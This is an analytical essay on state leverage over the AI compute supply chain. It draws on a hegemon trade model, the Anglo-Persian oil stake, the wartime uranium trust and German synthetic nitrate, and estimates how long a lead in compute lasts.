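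Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only as a likely further case for the theory, and they expect markets with many suppliers to fall outside it. Nvidia's programming platform fits the theory well, since developers choose it partly because so many others already have. ASML's position has a different source. Chipmakers buy its scanners because nobody else can make them, and a rival that succeeded would not have to persuade the whole industry to switch at once. ASML would therefore lose its hold if another company solved a very hard engineering problem, whereas Nvidia's software could keep customers loyal even after a competitor had produced an equally good chip.

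### Why the last tenth of supply counts most

Clayton and colleagues model the argument mathematically, with one dominant state they call a hegemon. The hegemon tells foreign firms to do something costly, such as making a payment or dropping another supplier, and threatens to withdraw the inputs it controls if they refuse. A firm will comply as long as complying costs less than losing the inputs. The hegemon can therefore demand at most the difference between what the firm earns with those inputs and what it could earn with the best substitutes.

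That difference grows unevenly. Take all the foreign versions of some input that a country buys, and let ω be the share that the hegemon controls. Let σ stand for how easily buyers can swap one version for another, with higher numbers meaning easier. If the hegemon withdraws its share, the effective price of the whole foreign bundle rises by this factor:

(1 / (1 − ω)) ^ (1 / (σ − 1))

For financial services, which are hard to replace, the paper sets σ at 1.78. Losing 80 per cent of supply then makes the bundle about 8 times as expensive, and losing 90 per cent makes it about 19 times as expensive. For ordinary goods, with σ at 6, the same losses make it only about 1.4 and 1.6 times as expensive. The increase for financial services is so steep because buyers must rely on the remaining supply, which halves when the hegemon's share goes from 80 to 90 per cent.

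A second supplier with a tenth of the market can remove much of a hegemon's power over a small or medium-sized economy. The new supplier gains less power than the hegemon loses, because its share is too small to threaten anyone with. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain a lot of security by diversifying a few critical inputs while leaving the rest of their trade alone.

The paper's measure of power depends on the price factor, how much a country spends on the input, and whether its own producers can fill the gap. The estimates use 2019 data on finance and very broad groups of goods, and do not cover AI chips separately. Applying the formula to compute raises two problems. It has no finite answer when one supplier has the entire market, as ASML does. It also assumes that the remaining suppliers can take on new customers without raising their prices. That may be reasonable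 for a small country looking for another bank, but a large country looking for another foundry would probably find the factories full, so a rival with a tenth of the chip market may offer less protection than the model implies.

### Why others leave, and what a promise is worth

Governments can foresee this kind of threat, so in the model they act before the hegemon does, by subsidising a domestic alternative or restricting use of the foreign system. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a country's firms earn 100 with the hegemon's system and 60 with a domestic one. Once they depend on the foreign system, the hegemon can demand almost 40, leaving them with little more than 60. Meanwhile, the domestic system has stayed small because few firms used it. With more users it might have been worth 70, so the country does better to shut out the foreign system from the start.

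In the simplest version of the model, every country reasons this way and the network breaks up completely. The hegemon ends up with no power, and the other countries lose the gains from sharing one system. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark. In their fuller model, the network breaks up only partly.

The hegemon can avoid this by promising restraint. If it commits in advance to take only 10 of the 100, firms in the other country keep 90 and their government has far less reason to build a substitute. Both sides gain, but the promise has to be binding, because once others depend on the hegemon, it will be tempted to take the full 40. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a powerful state may support bodies like the World Trade Organization partly because their rules make its promise of restraint believable.

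Those who want governments to secure control early can point out that the last few per cent of supply are worth the most, which is a reason to seek control of a whole stage of the supply chain or to bring in allies. Those who prefer to wait can answer that taking control without a believable limit gives every customer a reason to look for other suppliers.

The model has only one hegemon, though, while several states can withhold something needed for compute. It also assumes that the hegemon wants concessions. A government that wants to keep a rival from building advanced AI is not seeking a concession in exchange for resuming sales, and promising restraint would defeat its purpose. The pending bills on chip exports would move American policy on China closer to this approach. The model is a better guide to how the United States might treat countries it would be content to keep as customers.

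### Which state holds which stage

No state has jurisdiction over the whole supply chain, so several states have leverage over one another. The table shows where the main suppliers are based and what each needs from abroad.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Jurisdiction | Needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | United States | Foundries that can make the designs |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Manufacture in Taiwan, memory from South Korea |
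| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | German mirrors, American light sources |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan | Dutch scanners, American software |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States | Foreign chipmaking machines |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Memory from South Korea |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | Chips made in Taiwan |
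| Gallium | Chinese refiners | China | Foreign buyers |

The United States controls more stages of the supply chain than any other country, but it depends on others to make its best chips. It could stop ASML's production by withholding light sources, and the Dutch government could stop TSMC's expansion by withholding scanners. China faces most of these threats, but it can also threaten to restrict mineral exports, and has already done so.

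Taiwan is the most exposed point in the supply chain. It makes 92 per cent of leading-edge processors, according to Akimitsu, though that figure comes from a 2021 report. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They used a language model to identify who supplies whom from more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and company announcements. They then ranked organisations by how far upstream they are, meaning how much others depend on what they provide, and TSMC came first.

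TSMC is not among the fifteen organisations with the most connections, a list headed by Google and Nvidia. Counting connections would miss a firm that matters greatly to a supply chain but deals directly with few customers. ASML sells to TSMC and should be above it in the ranking, but it is not among the leading names the paper lists. This is probably because the search started from companies that make AI models, whose press coverage seldom mentions lithography scanners. The map is evidence of TSMC's importance, but it does not measure the company's market share.

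Taiwan's position in chipmaking probably doesn't give its government much leverage over friendly governments. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and for whatever help it might get in a war, and American firms are TSMC's most important customers, so a threat to cut them off would be hard to believe. Taiwan's position does get it attention, because other governments have a strong interest in the island staying safe. They also have an interest in getting factories built elsewhere, as in Arizona, where TSMC already makes chips, and each new plant abroad makes Taiwan's safety matter slightly less to them.

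Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, and a blockade or an invasion could stop the supply of advanced chips to everyone. That would disrupt the supply without giving Beijing control over it. To run captured factories, an occupier would still need Dutch engineers to service the scanners, American software, imported materials and staff who know how to operate the plants. The Dutch government had a milder version of this problem with Nexperia.

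### When concentration gives little leverage

A buyer with a large stock can wait out a threat, but how long depends on the product. World production of gallium in 2025 was about 909 tonnes, which by volume would fit into three large shipping containers, so storing several years' supply mainly requires deciding to do so. AI chips are harder to hoard because they lose value as better ones arrive. But a data centre can keep using the processors it has already installed, so an embargo slows its growth without shutting it down. Cloud customers lack this protection because they own nothing they could store, and a provider can close their accounts the same day.

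Substitutes matter as much as stocks, and they can appear fairly quickly. According to Akimitsu, the share of electric-car batteries made without cobalt rose from about 10 per cent in 2020 to more than 55 per cent in 2025, which weakened whatever hold cobalt refiners had over carmakers. Rare earths are harder to replace. Magnets without them have about a tenth of the strength of the best ones, so manufacturers mostly respond to high prices by using less rare-earth material in each magnet. Compute is somewhere between the two. A developer without the newest chips can link together more of the older ones, which takes more electricity and time, or train a smaller model, which lowers quality.

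Leverage also shrinks when the supplier needs the buyer. An entry in Cen and colleagues' dataset records a plan by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Washington allowed the sales. A refusal would cost Nvidia those sales, so it will lobby for approval. While chips are scarce, a ban costs Nvidia little because it can sell the same processors to someone else. In a glut, a ban would hurt Nvidia about as much as the buyer, and officials would find the threat harder to keep up.

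Gallium is at the other extreme. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, the world's output in 2025 would have been worth less than $1 billion, a trivial sum for an economy of China's size. China can therefore withhold it at almost no cost to itself, but any government worried about losing supply can also afford to stockpile it.

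## How chips differ from oil, uranium and other older resources

Governments have tried to secure oil, uranium and nitrate before their rivals could, or to cut rivals off from them. Some of these attempts worked for decades, and others failed within a few years. How useful they are as a guide to compute depends on how much chips resemble these older resources in ways other than high demand.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a test for when a good deserves attention from the highest levels of a state:

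strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the good's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that a firm, or one branch of the armed forces, ignores because it falls on somebody else. Nationalization here is the extent to which those costs and benefits fall on one country and not on its rivals. It doesn't refer to state ownership, so "rivalry" is a clearer name for it.

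Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a good that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. Machine guns are essential to infantry platoons, but they fail on externality because most countries can make or buy them easily. ITER, a fusion reactor that 35 nations are building together, would be very hard for a competing project to match, but it fails on rivalry because any advances it makes will spread across many countries.

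AI chips rate highly on importance, externalities and rivalry, though rivalry is less certain. They are as important as AI itself. A cloud company that buys everything from one foundry gets a good price but doesn't account for what its country would lose if that foundry stopped. The chips themselves are rivalrous, since a processor in one country's data centre is unavailable to data centres elsewhere. Their output is less so, because customers abroad can rent the machines and anyone can download an open-weight model. There are no agreed numbers for these factors. Ding and Dafoe offer the formula as an aid to diagnosis, and it doesn't determine whether a government should act now or later.

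### Three reasons a good can be strategic

Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality, which they call logics. Oil and chips show all of them.

The cumulative logic applies to goods whose leading producers get harder to catch as they gain scale and experience. Such advantages usually fade once a technology matures, as happened in steel. Ding and Dafoe treat integrated circuits as an exception, because the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years while costs have halved. By the time a follower masters one generation, the leader is already selling the next. This suggests that an early lead in chips lasts, provided the leader can reach the customers. For example, American supercomputer makers had 85 per cent of the European public-sector market by 1993 but failed to break into Japan, which protected its own industry.

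The infrastructure logic covers goods that benefit the economy or the armed forces more widely than the original investors can charge for. Railways are the standard example. Better chips similarly improve computers, machine tools and robots. Ding and Dafoe thought this logic the most important of the three for AI, and expected the benefits to take decades to spread, as electricity's did. On that view, a country gains more from having many firms that can use AI well than from keeping chips away from others. They wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and developers have since bought far more computing power. Access to chips is therefore more pressing than it looked then, although a country still has to learn to use them.

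The dependency logic applies to essential goods that have few suppliers and few substitutes, and whose loss would do serious harm. Domestic suppliers can pose this risk too. In 1988 Avtex, an American clothing company, announced that it was closing. It was the only maker of a rayon fibre that American missiles and rockets needed, so officials and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep it open. Likewise, a government that brought its only chip supplier under national control would still depend on one supplier.

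These logics can conflict. American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Stopping their sales to China would exploit China's dependence on them, but European and Japanese competitors could take over the lost sales and gain the experience that comes with them. Controls can also restrict the wrong suppliers. In 1986 the United States began negotiating limits on imports of machine tools from Japan and other countries, partly because it feared depending on Japan. The limits also held back new suppliers in Europe that were starting to reduce that dependence.

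### Britain buys an oil company

Winston Churchill faced a conflict of this kind when he ran the Royal Navy before the First World War. Oil-burning ships were faster and more efficient than coal-burning ones, and had a longer range. But Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import its oil from distant countries.

Winston Churchill wanted the government to buy a supplier. In 1914 the British government agreed to pay £2.2 million for 51 per cent of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company. The company held a sixty-year concession, granted in 1901, to look for oil across most of Persia, now Iran. It had found oil in 1908 but was short of money. Parliament approved the purchase in June, weeks before the First World War began. The government could appoint two directors with a veto on matters such as naval and foreign policy, and it promised to leave ordinary business decisions to the company. A separate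 contract secured fuel for the navy for twenty years.

The stake Churchill bought in Anglo-Persian worked well as a source of oil and was a very good investment. Persian production grew more than tenfold between 1912 and 1918, and by late 1916 the company was meeting about a fifth of the navy's needs. But Britain still depended on the United States for most of its wartime oil, and the purchase did not stop Germany from getting oil elsewhere.

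Britain kept its main hold on Persian oil for 37 years, until Iran nationalised the industry in 1951. Iran had already forced a renegotiation of the concession in the early 1930s. After nationalisation, the British government still owned its shares in the oil company, but the company had lost its oilfields. Britain organised a boycott, and Iran's exports almost stopped. In August 1953, American and British intelligence services helped overthrow the Iranian prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. The following year the company, now called British Petroleum, returned with a 40 per cent share in a consortium of mostly American firms. Britain sold its last large block of shares in the company in 1987.

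Britain's stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company is the best precedent for acting early. The price was low, the oil came when the navy needed it, and the advantage lasted for a generation. But Britain got those terms from a young company that badly needed cash, whereas Nvidia is among the most valuable companies in the world. The stake also eventually failed in the same way as Dutch control of Nexperia, because the company the government controlled was operating in territory controlled by another government.

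### The attempt to corner uranium

Three decades later, in June 1944, the United States and Britain made a more ambitious attempt when they set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, another metal that can yield bomb fuel, around the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, chaired the trust. He wanted to get ore for the project and keep it from other countries, above all the Soviet Union, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). His staff searched tens of thousands of documents for deposits in more than fifty countries. Between 1944 and 1947, Groves put $37.5 million into an account that did not go through the usual audits.

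The best ore was in the Belgian Congo, at a mine that had closed in 1937 and flooded. On 26 September 1944, Belgium's foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, sent the American ambassador in London the terms of a secret agreement (*The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador*). The trust would buy ore containing 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, about 1,560 tonnes. The American and British governments would also have first refusal on all the Congo's uranium and thorium until the mining company had delivered that ore, and for ten years afterwards. In return, they would help the company get the materials it needed to reopen the mine and give Belgium a fair part in any commercial energy they produced from the ore.

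Four days later, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the American government's senior science advisers, warned the secretary of war in a memo that the plan could not work for long. They wrote that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials and that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the memo as one of the earliest American proposals for sharing atomic science under international inspection.

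The countries in the trust's group controlled almost all the uranium being mined in 1945, but a much smaller share of the deposits that might be developed later. Groves reported the figures on 3 December 1945 in a letter published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*. The group controlled 97 per cent of the output of existing producers, which later accounts often misreport as 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. It controlled 60 per cent of the large, poorer deposits that companies could develop soon, and Sweden had the rest. It controlled only 35 per cent of the deposits that a country might develop in ten years or more if it ignored the cost, and Russia and Argentina shared the other 65 per cent.

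So how secure the trust's control looked depended on how much a rival would spend. Groves thought the Soviet Union probably could not use its own ore unless it disregarded costs completely, which is almost exactly what Joseph Stalin did. Gordin argues in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that American forecasters failed to allow for a ruler who could force an impoverished country to build a nuclear industry, hunt for uranium across Central Asia and strip factories from the countries his army occupied.

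Groves also accepted that complete control was impossible. He treated 100 tons of uranium and thorium as the smallest practical working stock for an atomic project, so a country that could obtain a few hundred tons could start one, however much ore the trust had bought.

The Soviet Union got its ore partly by copying the trust. The Red Army occupied the mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia in August 1945. On 23 November, ten days before Groves sent his letter, the two governments signed a secret treaty that made Moscow the only buyer. Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* notes that the treaty closely resembled the Belgian agreement, which Soviet spies may have supplied as a model. Better ore then turned up in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany. Nobody had known in August 1945 that Europe's richest deposits were there. Groves's list of places where prospectors might still find uranium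 included China and Portuguese West Africa but not Germany.

By 1948 mines in the Soviet Union and its neighbours were producing enough uranium to enrich on an industrial scale. The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. The attempt had lasted five years, from the creation of the trust to the end of the American monopoly. Uranium also turned out to be fairly plentiful. Few people had looked for it before the war because its main use was as a yellow pigment.

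The trust still seems to have achieved something. Gordin believes the shortage of uranium significantly hampered the Soviet project, but nobody can tell whether it delayed Stalin by six months or three years, because he was also short of industry and labour.

The corner on uranium ore may also have made Groves overconfident. In the autumn of 1945, his estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb ranged from five years to twenty. Physicists who knew less about the world's ore but had met their Soviet colleagues before the war tended to say five or six. Groves's poor opinion of Soviet industry explains much of the difference, but an official who holds what seems to be nearly all of a scarce material also has reason to think he has time.

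### Bargaining from a monopoly

The United States offered to put atomic energy under international control while it still held the monopoly. In March 1946, a group of experts that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and dangerous atomic plants. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan that June, made it tougher. His version removed the permanent Security Council members' veto over atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment. It also left mining to private companies and began with a survey of each country's raw materials.

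That survey was a serious problem for the Soviet Union because it would have had to reveal where its uranium was while the Americans still had all their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the United States could then have abandoned the process without losing much. The Soviet Union replied within days by proposing that the Americans destroy their bombs first and that the veto stay. In December 1946, ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

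Taking control early shaped the American offer, since each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. But Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail, including mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, neither government expected much from the talks except propaganda.

The secret contracts did more specific damage by leaving small countries less free to speak up for common rules once a great power had signed for their supply. In January 1946 the Czechoslovak foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, told the United Nations that his country wanted its uranium used only for peaceful purposes. His own government rebuked him within a day, because it had promised the ore to Moscow. In Zeman's view, Czechoslovakia wasted a chance to take a stand on international control. Belgium had also limited its freedom, by agreeing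 to use Congo ore for energy only with American and British consent. A government that signed exclusive chip contracts with South Korea or the Netherlands could similarly keep those countries from speaking up for common rules.

### Nitrate, which Germany learned to make

When war began in August 1914, Britain cut Germany off from Chile's nitrate with a naval blockade rather than by buying the mines. Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrate, which armies needed for explosives and farmers for fertiliser. The German army had planned for a short war and held too little nitrate to fight a long one.

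German chemists already had a solution that worked on a modest scale. Fritz Haber had shown in 1909 how to make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air. The chemical company BASF had opened a plant using his process at Oppau in 1913, and another known process could turn ammonia into nitric acid for explosives. With government support, BASF combined the two processes and began producing nitrate in quantity in 1915. A much larger works at Leuna followed in 1917. Captured nitrate stocks helped cover the shortage in the meantime.

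The blockade therefore gave Britain less than a year in which a nitrate shortage might have stopped the German guns. The blockade hurt German farmers for longer, because most of the new plants' output went to explosives. Ding and Dafoe note that Germany might have lost the war much earlier without synthetic nitrogen.

Chile took no part in the blockade but suffered the lasting loss. Other countries built ammonia plants after the war, and by the early 1930s Chile supplied only a small part of the world's nitrogen. A supplier can lose its market position because someone else cut off its exports to weaken a rival, and ASML and TSMC have more reason to worry about this than Washington does.

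How long a chip embargo would work may depend on what the target already has in its laboratories, as it did with nitrate. Germany had to enlarge a working process, which is much quicker than inventing one. China already makes AI chips that are usable but inferior to Nvidia's best. It has no commercial replacement for ASML's EUV scanners. If China were cut off from both, it would probably replace the chips long before the scanners.

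### Factories in place of mines

Uranium took the Americans by surprise because it lay in places nobody had searched. EUV scanners are manufactured, so new sources can't be discovered by chance in the same way. AI supply also depends on fewer companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) counts one to three companies at many steps in AI supply, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use (civilian and military) goods that nuclear exporters agree to control. On this point chips favour early action more than uranium did, because a government has fewer suppliers to secure and is less likely to overlook one.

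Because chips are manufactured, their producers also lack a protection that owners of oil deposits have. A country without oil can't create deposits, but it can train engineers to make chips, just as it can build its own mineral refineries. Once a rival has learned to make an advanced chip, nobody can take that knowledge away by outbidding it, as they could for a drilling concession. Manufacturing therefore helps a government that wants control for ten years but hurts one that wants it for fifty.

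### What happens to a stockpile

Uranium ore and oil can be stored for decades, and the United States has kept large oil reserves in underground caverns since the 1970s. An AI chip stored for five years would still work, but by then a buyer could get the same computing power for much less.

Suppose a government spends $10 billion on AI chips and stores them in case a rival cuts off supply. Suppose also, for illustration, that new chips offer 30 per cent more performance per dollar each year. After three years, new chips would do about 2.2 times as much work for the money (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), so the same computing power would cost about $4.6 billion. After five years, it would cost about $2.7 billion. The table gives the replacement cost at this rate, a slower one and a faster one.

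| Annual improvement | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8.3 billion | $5.8 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 30% | $7.7 billion | $4.6 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 50% | $6.7 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.3 billion |

The real loss could be larger, because old chips usually need more electricity for the same work. It could also be smaller, because prices rise in a shortage and an old chip is worth a great deal to someone who can't buy a new one. A stockpile protects against a shortage, but holding chips costs far more than holding gallium, and it makes sense to use them in the meantime.

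Ageing is therefore a reason to wait before buying chips in bulk. It implies almost the opposite for a state that wants to deny chips to a rival. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of computing power. One is under embargo and cannot make its own chips. The other spends the price of its original 100 units again every year, and each year that money buys 30 per cent more computing power. It adds 130 units in the first year, 169 in the second and about 220 in the third, for a total of roughly 619. The country under embargo still has 100 units, about a sixth of its rival's total.

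Real countries smuggle, rent and build chips, so the gap would be narrower. But the example shows why control of a company that keeps producing better chips is worth more than a stockpile. The same pace of change is also a risk for the government, which will be left with an outdated supplier if a different design or firm takes the lead. Britain faced less of this risk with oil, because in 1914 it could be fairly sure that its ships would still need the same fuel in 1930.

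### A plant without its people

When the Soviet Union took over the uranium mines at Jáchymov, it could put almost anyone to work in them. Of the 7,966 people the mines employed in 1948, 3,563 were German prisoners of war, according to Zeman. Nobody could run a TSMC chip factory that way, because even if its foreign supplies continued, it would still need staff who know the plant.

Ding and Dafoe cite research on stealth aircraft that explains why the knowledge behind such technology is hard to take. Much of it is spread across an organisation whose members each know a part, so a rival can't get it by licensing the design, stealing the blueprints or even kidnapping the engineers. If chipmaking is similar, a government that seized a foundry against the will of its staff would not gain the knowledge needed to run it.

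Oil shares some of chipmaking's dependence on foreign expertise. When Iran took over the Abadan refinery in 1951, the foreign technicians it relied on left. But Iranian engineers kept part of it running, and Iran had more trouble finding buyers and tankers willing to defy the boycott. Crude oil also kept its value whoever pumped it, whereas half-finished wafers are worth very little.

Of all the differences, this one is the strongest argument against taking control early by force or sudden command. It has little bearing on a government stake that the company accepts, as Intel did. It gives some support to building a domestic industry early, because a country that wants its own experienced workforce in 2035 has to start training it well before then.

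### Chips are not burned

In 1941 the United States, which supplied 80 per cent of Japan's oil, imposed an embargo. Japan could not replace the fuel its ships burned, so its leaders could count how many months of fuel they had left. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, partly to clear the way for seizing the oilfields of South-East Asia.

Unlike an oil embargo, a chip embargo does not give a country's leaders a deadline to act, because installed processors keep running. The leaders have less reason to do something desperate and more time to develop a substitute. That makes chip controls a weaker means of coercion than an oil embargo, but also less dangerous.

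Because chips can be reused, a government that wants to deny them to a rival has a reason to act early. A barrel of oil sold to Japan in 1935 was gone by 1941, but a chip sold today may train models for another five years. Buyers know this too, so if a government spends a year debating a ban in public, they can use that year to order all the chips they can afford.

### The same chips with better software

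Engineers can get more out of a chip that a customer already owns. A new training method may produce an equally capable model with half the calculations on the same machines, and other developers can often copy the method from a published paper. Oil has no close equivalent, since a navy that wanted to use less of it had to build new engines. Belfield lists large improvements in algorithms, and methods that spread training across many sites, among the developments that would weaken his proposals for governing AI through chips.

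Suppose that better software halves the computing power needed for a given task every year. Two years from now, a country with a quarter as many chips as its rival could do what the rival can do today. But if the software is public, the rival will improve just as fast and still have four times the computing power. Better software therefore helps the country with fewer chips reach any particular ability, but it does not necessarily close the gap between the two countries.

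Chips differ from uranium in how much a state can usefully acquire. A country with enough bombs to survive an attack and strike back gains little from more, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops adding to a state's power. A government that wants early control to keep a lead can therefore benefit even if its rival gets plenty of chips. If it instead wants to stop a rival from ever building a dangerous kind of system, it is closer to Groves's position with uranium, because the rival needs only a certain amount of compute and better software reduces that amount every year.

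## The argument for acting first

The case for securing compute suppliers early depends on first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from acting before rivals. Being first does not guarantee it. Britain's purchase of a majority stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company benefited it for decades because the company had exclusive drilling rights. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. A government that secured chip suppliers first would gain a lasting advantage only if extra compute produced better AI and its rival could not soon catch up.

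### Who has the compute

Since 2022, the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power, China about 10 per cent (including the chips it makes itself), and all other countries combined about 18 per cent. These figures come from *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI, which calculated them from customs records and production data.

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google had about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which might add about three percentage points, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

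The American share of each year's new computing power seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 per cent of the chips over the whole period, but they were weaker and supplied less than 10 per cent of the computing power.

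A country's share of AI compute depends mostly on its recent chip purchases. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. With steady growth at that rate, chips sold in the past twelve months would make up about 60 per cent of all the AI compute ever sold. A country that gets most of the new chips therefore soon has most of the total. But a country that had fallen behind could close much of the gap in a year or two if it gained access to new chips, so a lead lasts only while the leader keeps control of the supply.

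A country's total compute is also a poor guide to how much its best AI developers can use. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the companies building the most advanced models. Chinese developers are short of compute by this narrower measure too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

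### How much capability the extra compute buys

The country with the most compute has also had the best models. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and by that score every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

The United States also has more money and a large share of the world's AI researchers, so the ranking alone does not prove that chips made the difference. But Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, has said that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*).

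The advantage from extra compute can be roughly measured in months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American developers have about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese developers. By itself, that would give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

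A 16-fold American advantage is four doublings, so each doubling would gain the United States a little over three months, if the relationship holds at larger ratios. A government that worked hard to raise the advantage from 16-fold to 32-fold might therefore gain only about the usual time between two releases from the same company.

Those who doubt the first premise argue that others can catch up using much less compute than the leader did. Egan, who supports American leadership in compute, reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train an equally capable model about every eight months. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need four halvings, or 32 months, to match today's best model through better algorithms alone. The actual lag is much shorter because followers also buy more chips every year and learn from the leader's models.

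A country with enough chips may not need to train its own model, because it can download and run an open-weight one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap on Epoch's capabilities index averaged 8 points over that period, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Another popular figure understates the American lead. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the United States spends 23 times as much as China on private AI investment but leads in performance by less than 3 per cent. The percentage comes from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. Only the difference between Arena scores is meaningful, because adding 1,000 points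 to every score would shrink the percentage without changing the ranking. Under the usual formula, a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

That is still a small lead, but votes on everyday questions are a poor test of the abilities that governments worry about. Heffernan also mentions a joint American and British assessment that found Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks.

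Supporters of early control have a better reply to the objection about efficiency. Compute determines how many copies of a model a country can run, as well as how good the model is. If two countries had equally capable AI agents and one had ten times the compute, it could run about ten times as many agents on software, weapons design or scientific research. Open-weight models trail the best models by only a short time, but that does not close this gap, because a downloaded model still needs chips to run on.

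The premise that compute brings national power is well supported, but the lead in model quality that compute provides lasts only months. The value of that lead depends on what the leading country can do in that time.

### Whether a lead compounds

A short lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. Better models write code, run experiments and help design chips, so the next model arrives sooner. The leading developer gets this help first.

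Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that each doubling in the ability of AI also doubles the amount of research a developer can do each month, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the one before, every doubling will take 12 months. If each needs only one and a half times as much, the second will take nine months and the third less than seven. The table shows how long each doubling would take under three assumptions.

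| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times as much | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 41 | 61 |

A rival that follows the same path six months later is half a doubling behind at the end of the first year. If research gets harder slowly, as in the top row, the rival is about 1.4 doublings behind when the leader finishes its fifth doubling, although the lag is still six months. In the bottom row, it is a tenth of a doubling behind at that point. The same head start can therefore become decisive or trivial, depending on how quickly research gets harder.

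AI researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. An AI system that suggests a thousand experiments is of limited use to a developer that can run only ten. If the supply of chips limits research, a state that controls it can slow a rival's progress even when the rival's AI is just as capable.

Egan expects advantages in compute to reinforce themselves, making it increasingly hard for other countries to catch up. Anthropic argues that AI already plays a growing part in training new models, and believes that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting now against distillation and the evasion of export controls. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict, so its forecast deserves some caution, but the lower end of its range is close to the 13 months that IFP's figures imply if nobody distils. About half of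 that lead would come from stopping distillation. Control over chip suppliers would not achieve this, and the job falls mainly to the companies that run the models.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. That would still put AI development in a row of the table where progress slows unless people keep adding chips, money and staff. The finding does not rule out stronger loops later, and people who expect them have a reason to want governments to control chips beforehand.

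A slower feedback loop already exists, in which good models earn revenue and attract investors, and developers spend the money on chips. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. They can do this by taking a larger share of the total, but once they use most of it, their growth will depend on how fast chip factories expand. Chinese companies are not obviously falling further behind in spending. Heffernan cites projections that the large American cloud companies will spend $764 billion in 2026 and China's major ones $102 billion. Some analysts put spending growth above 80 per cent in China and at about 76 per cent in the United States. If the American share of compute is rising anyway, one reason is that Chinese buyers get less computing power for their money.

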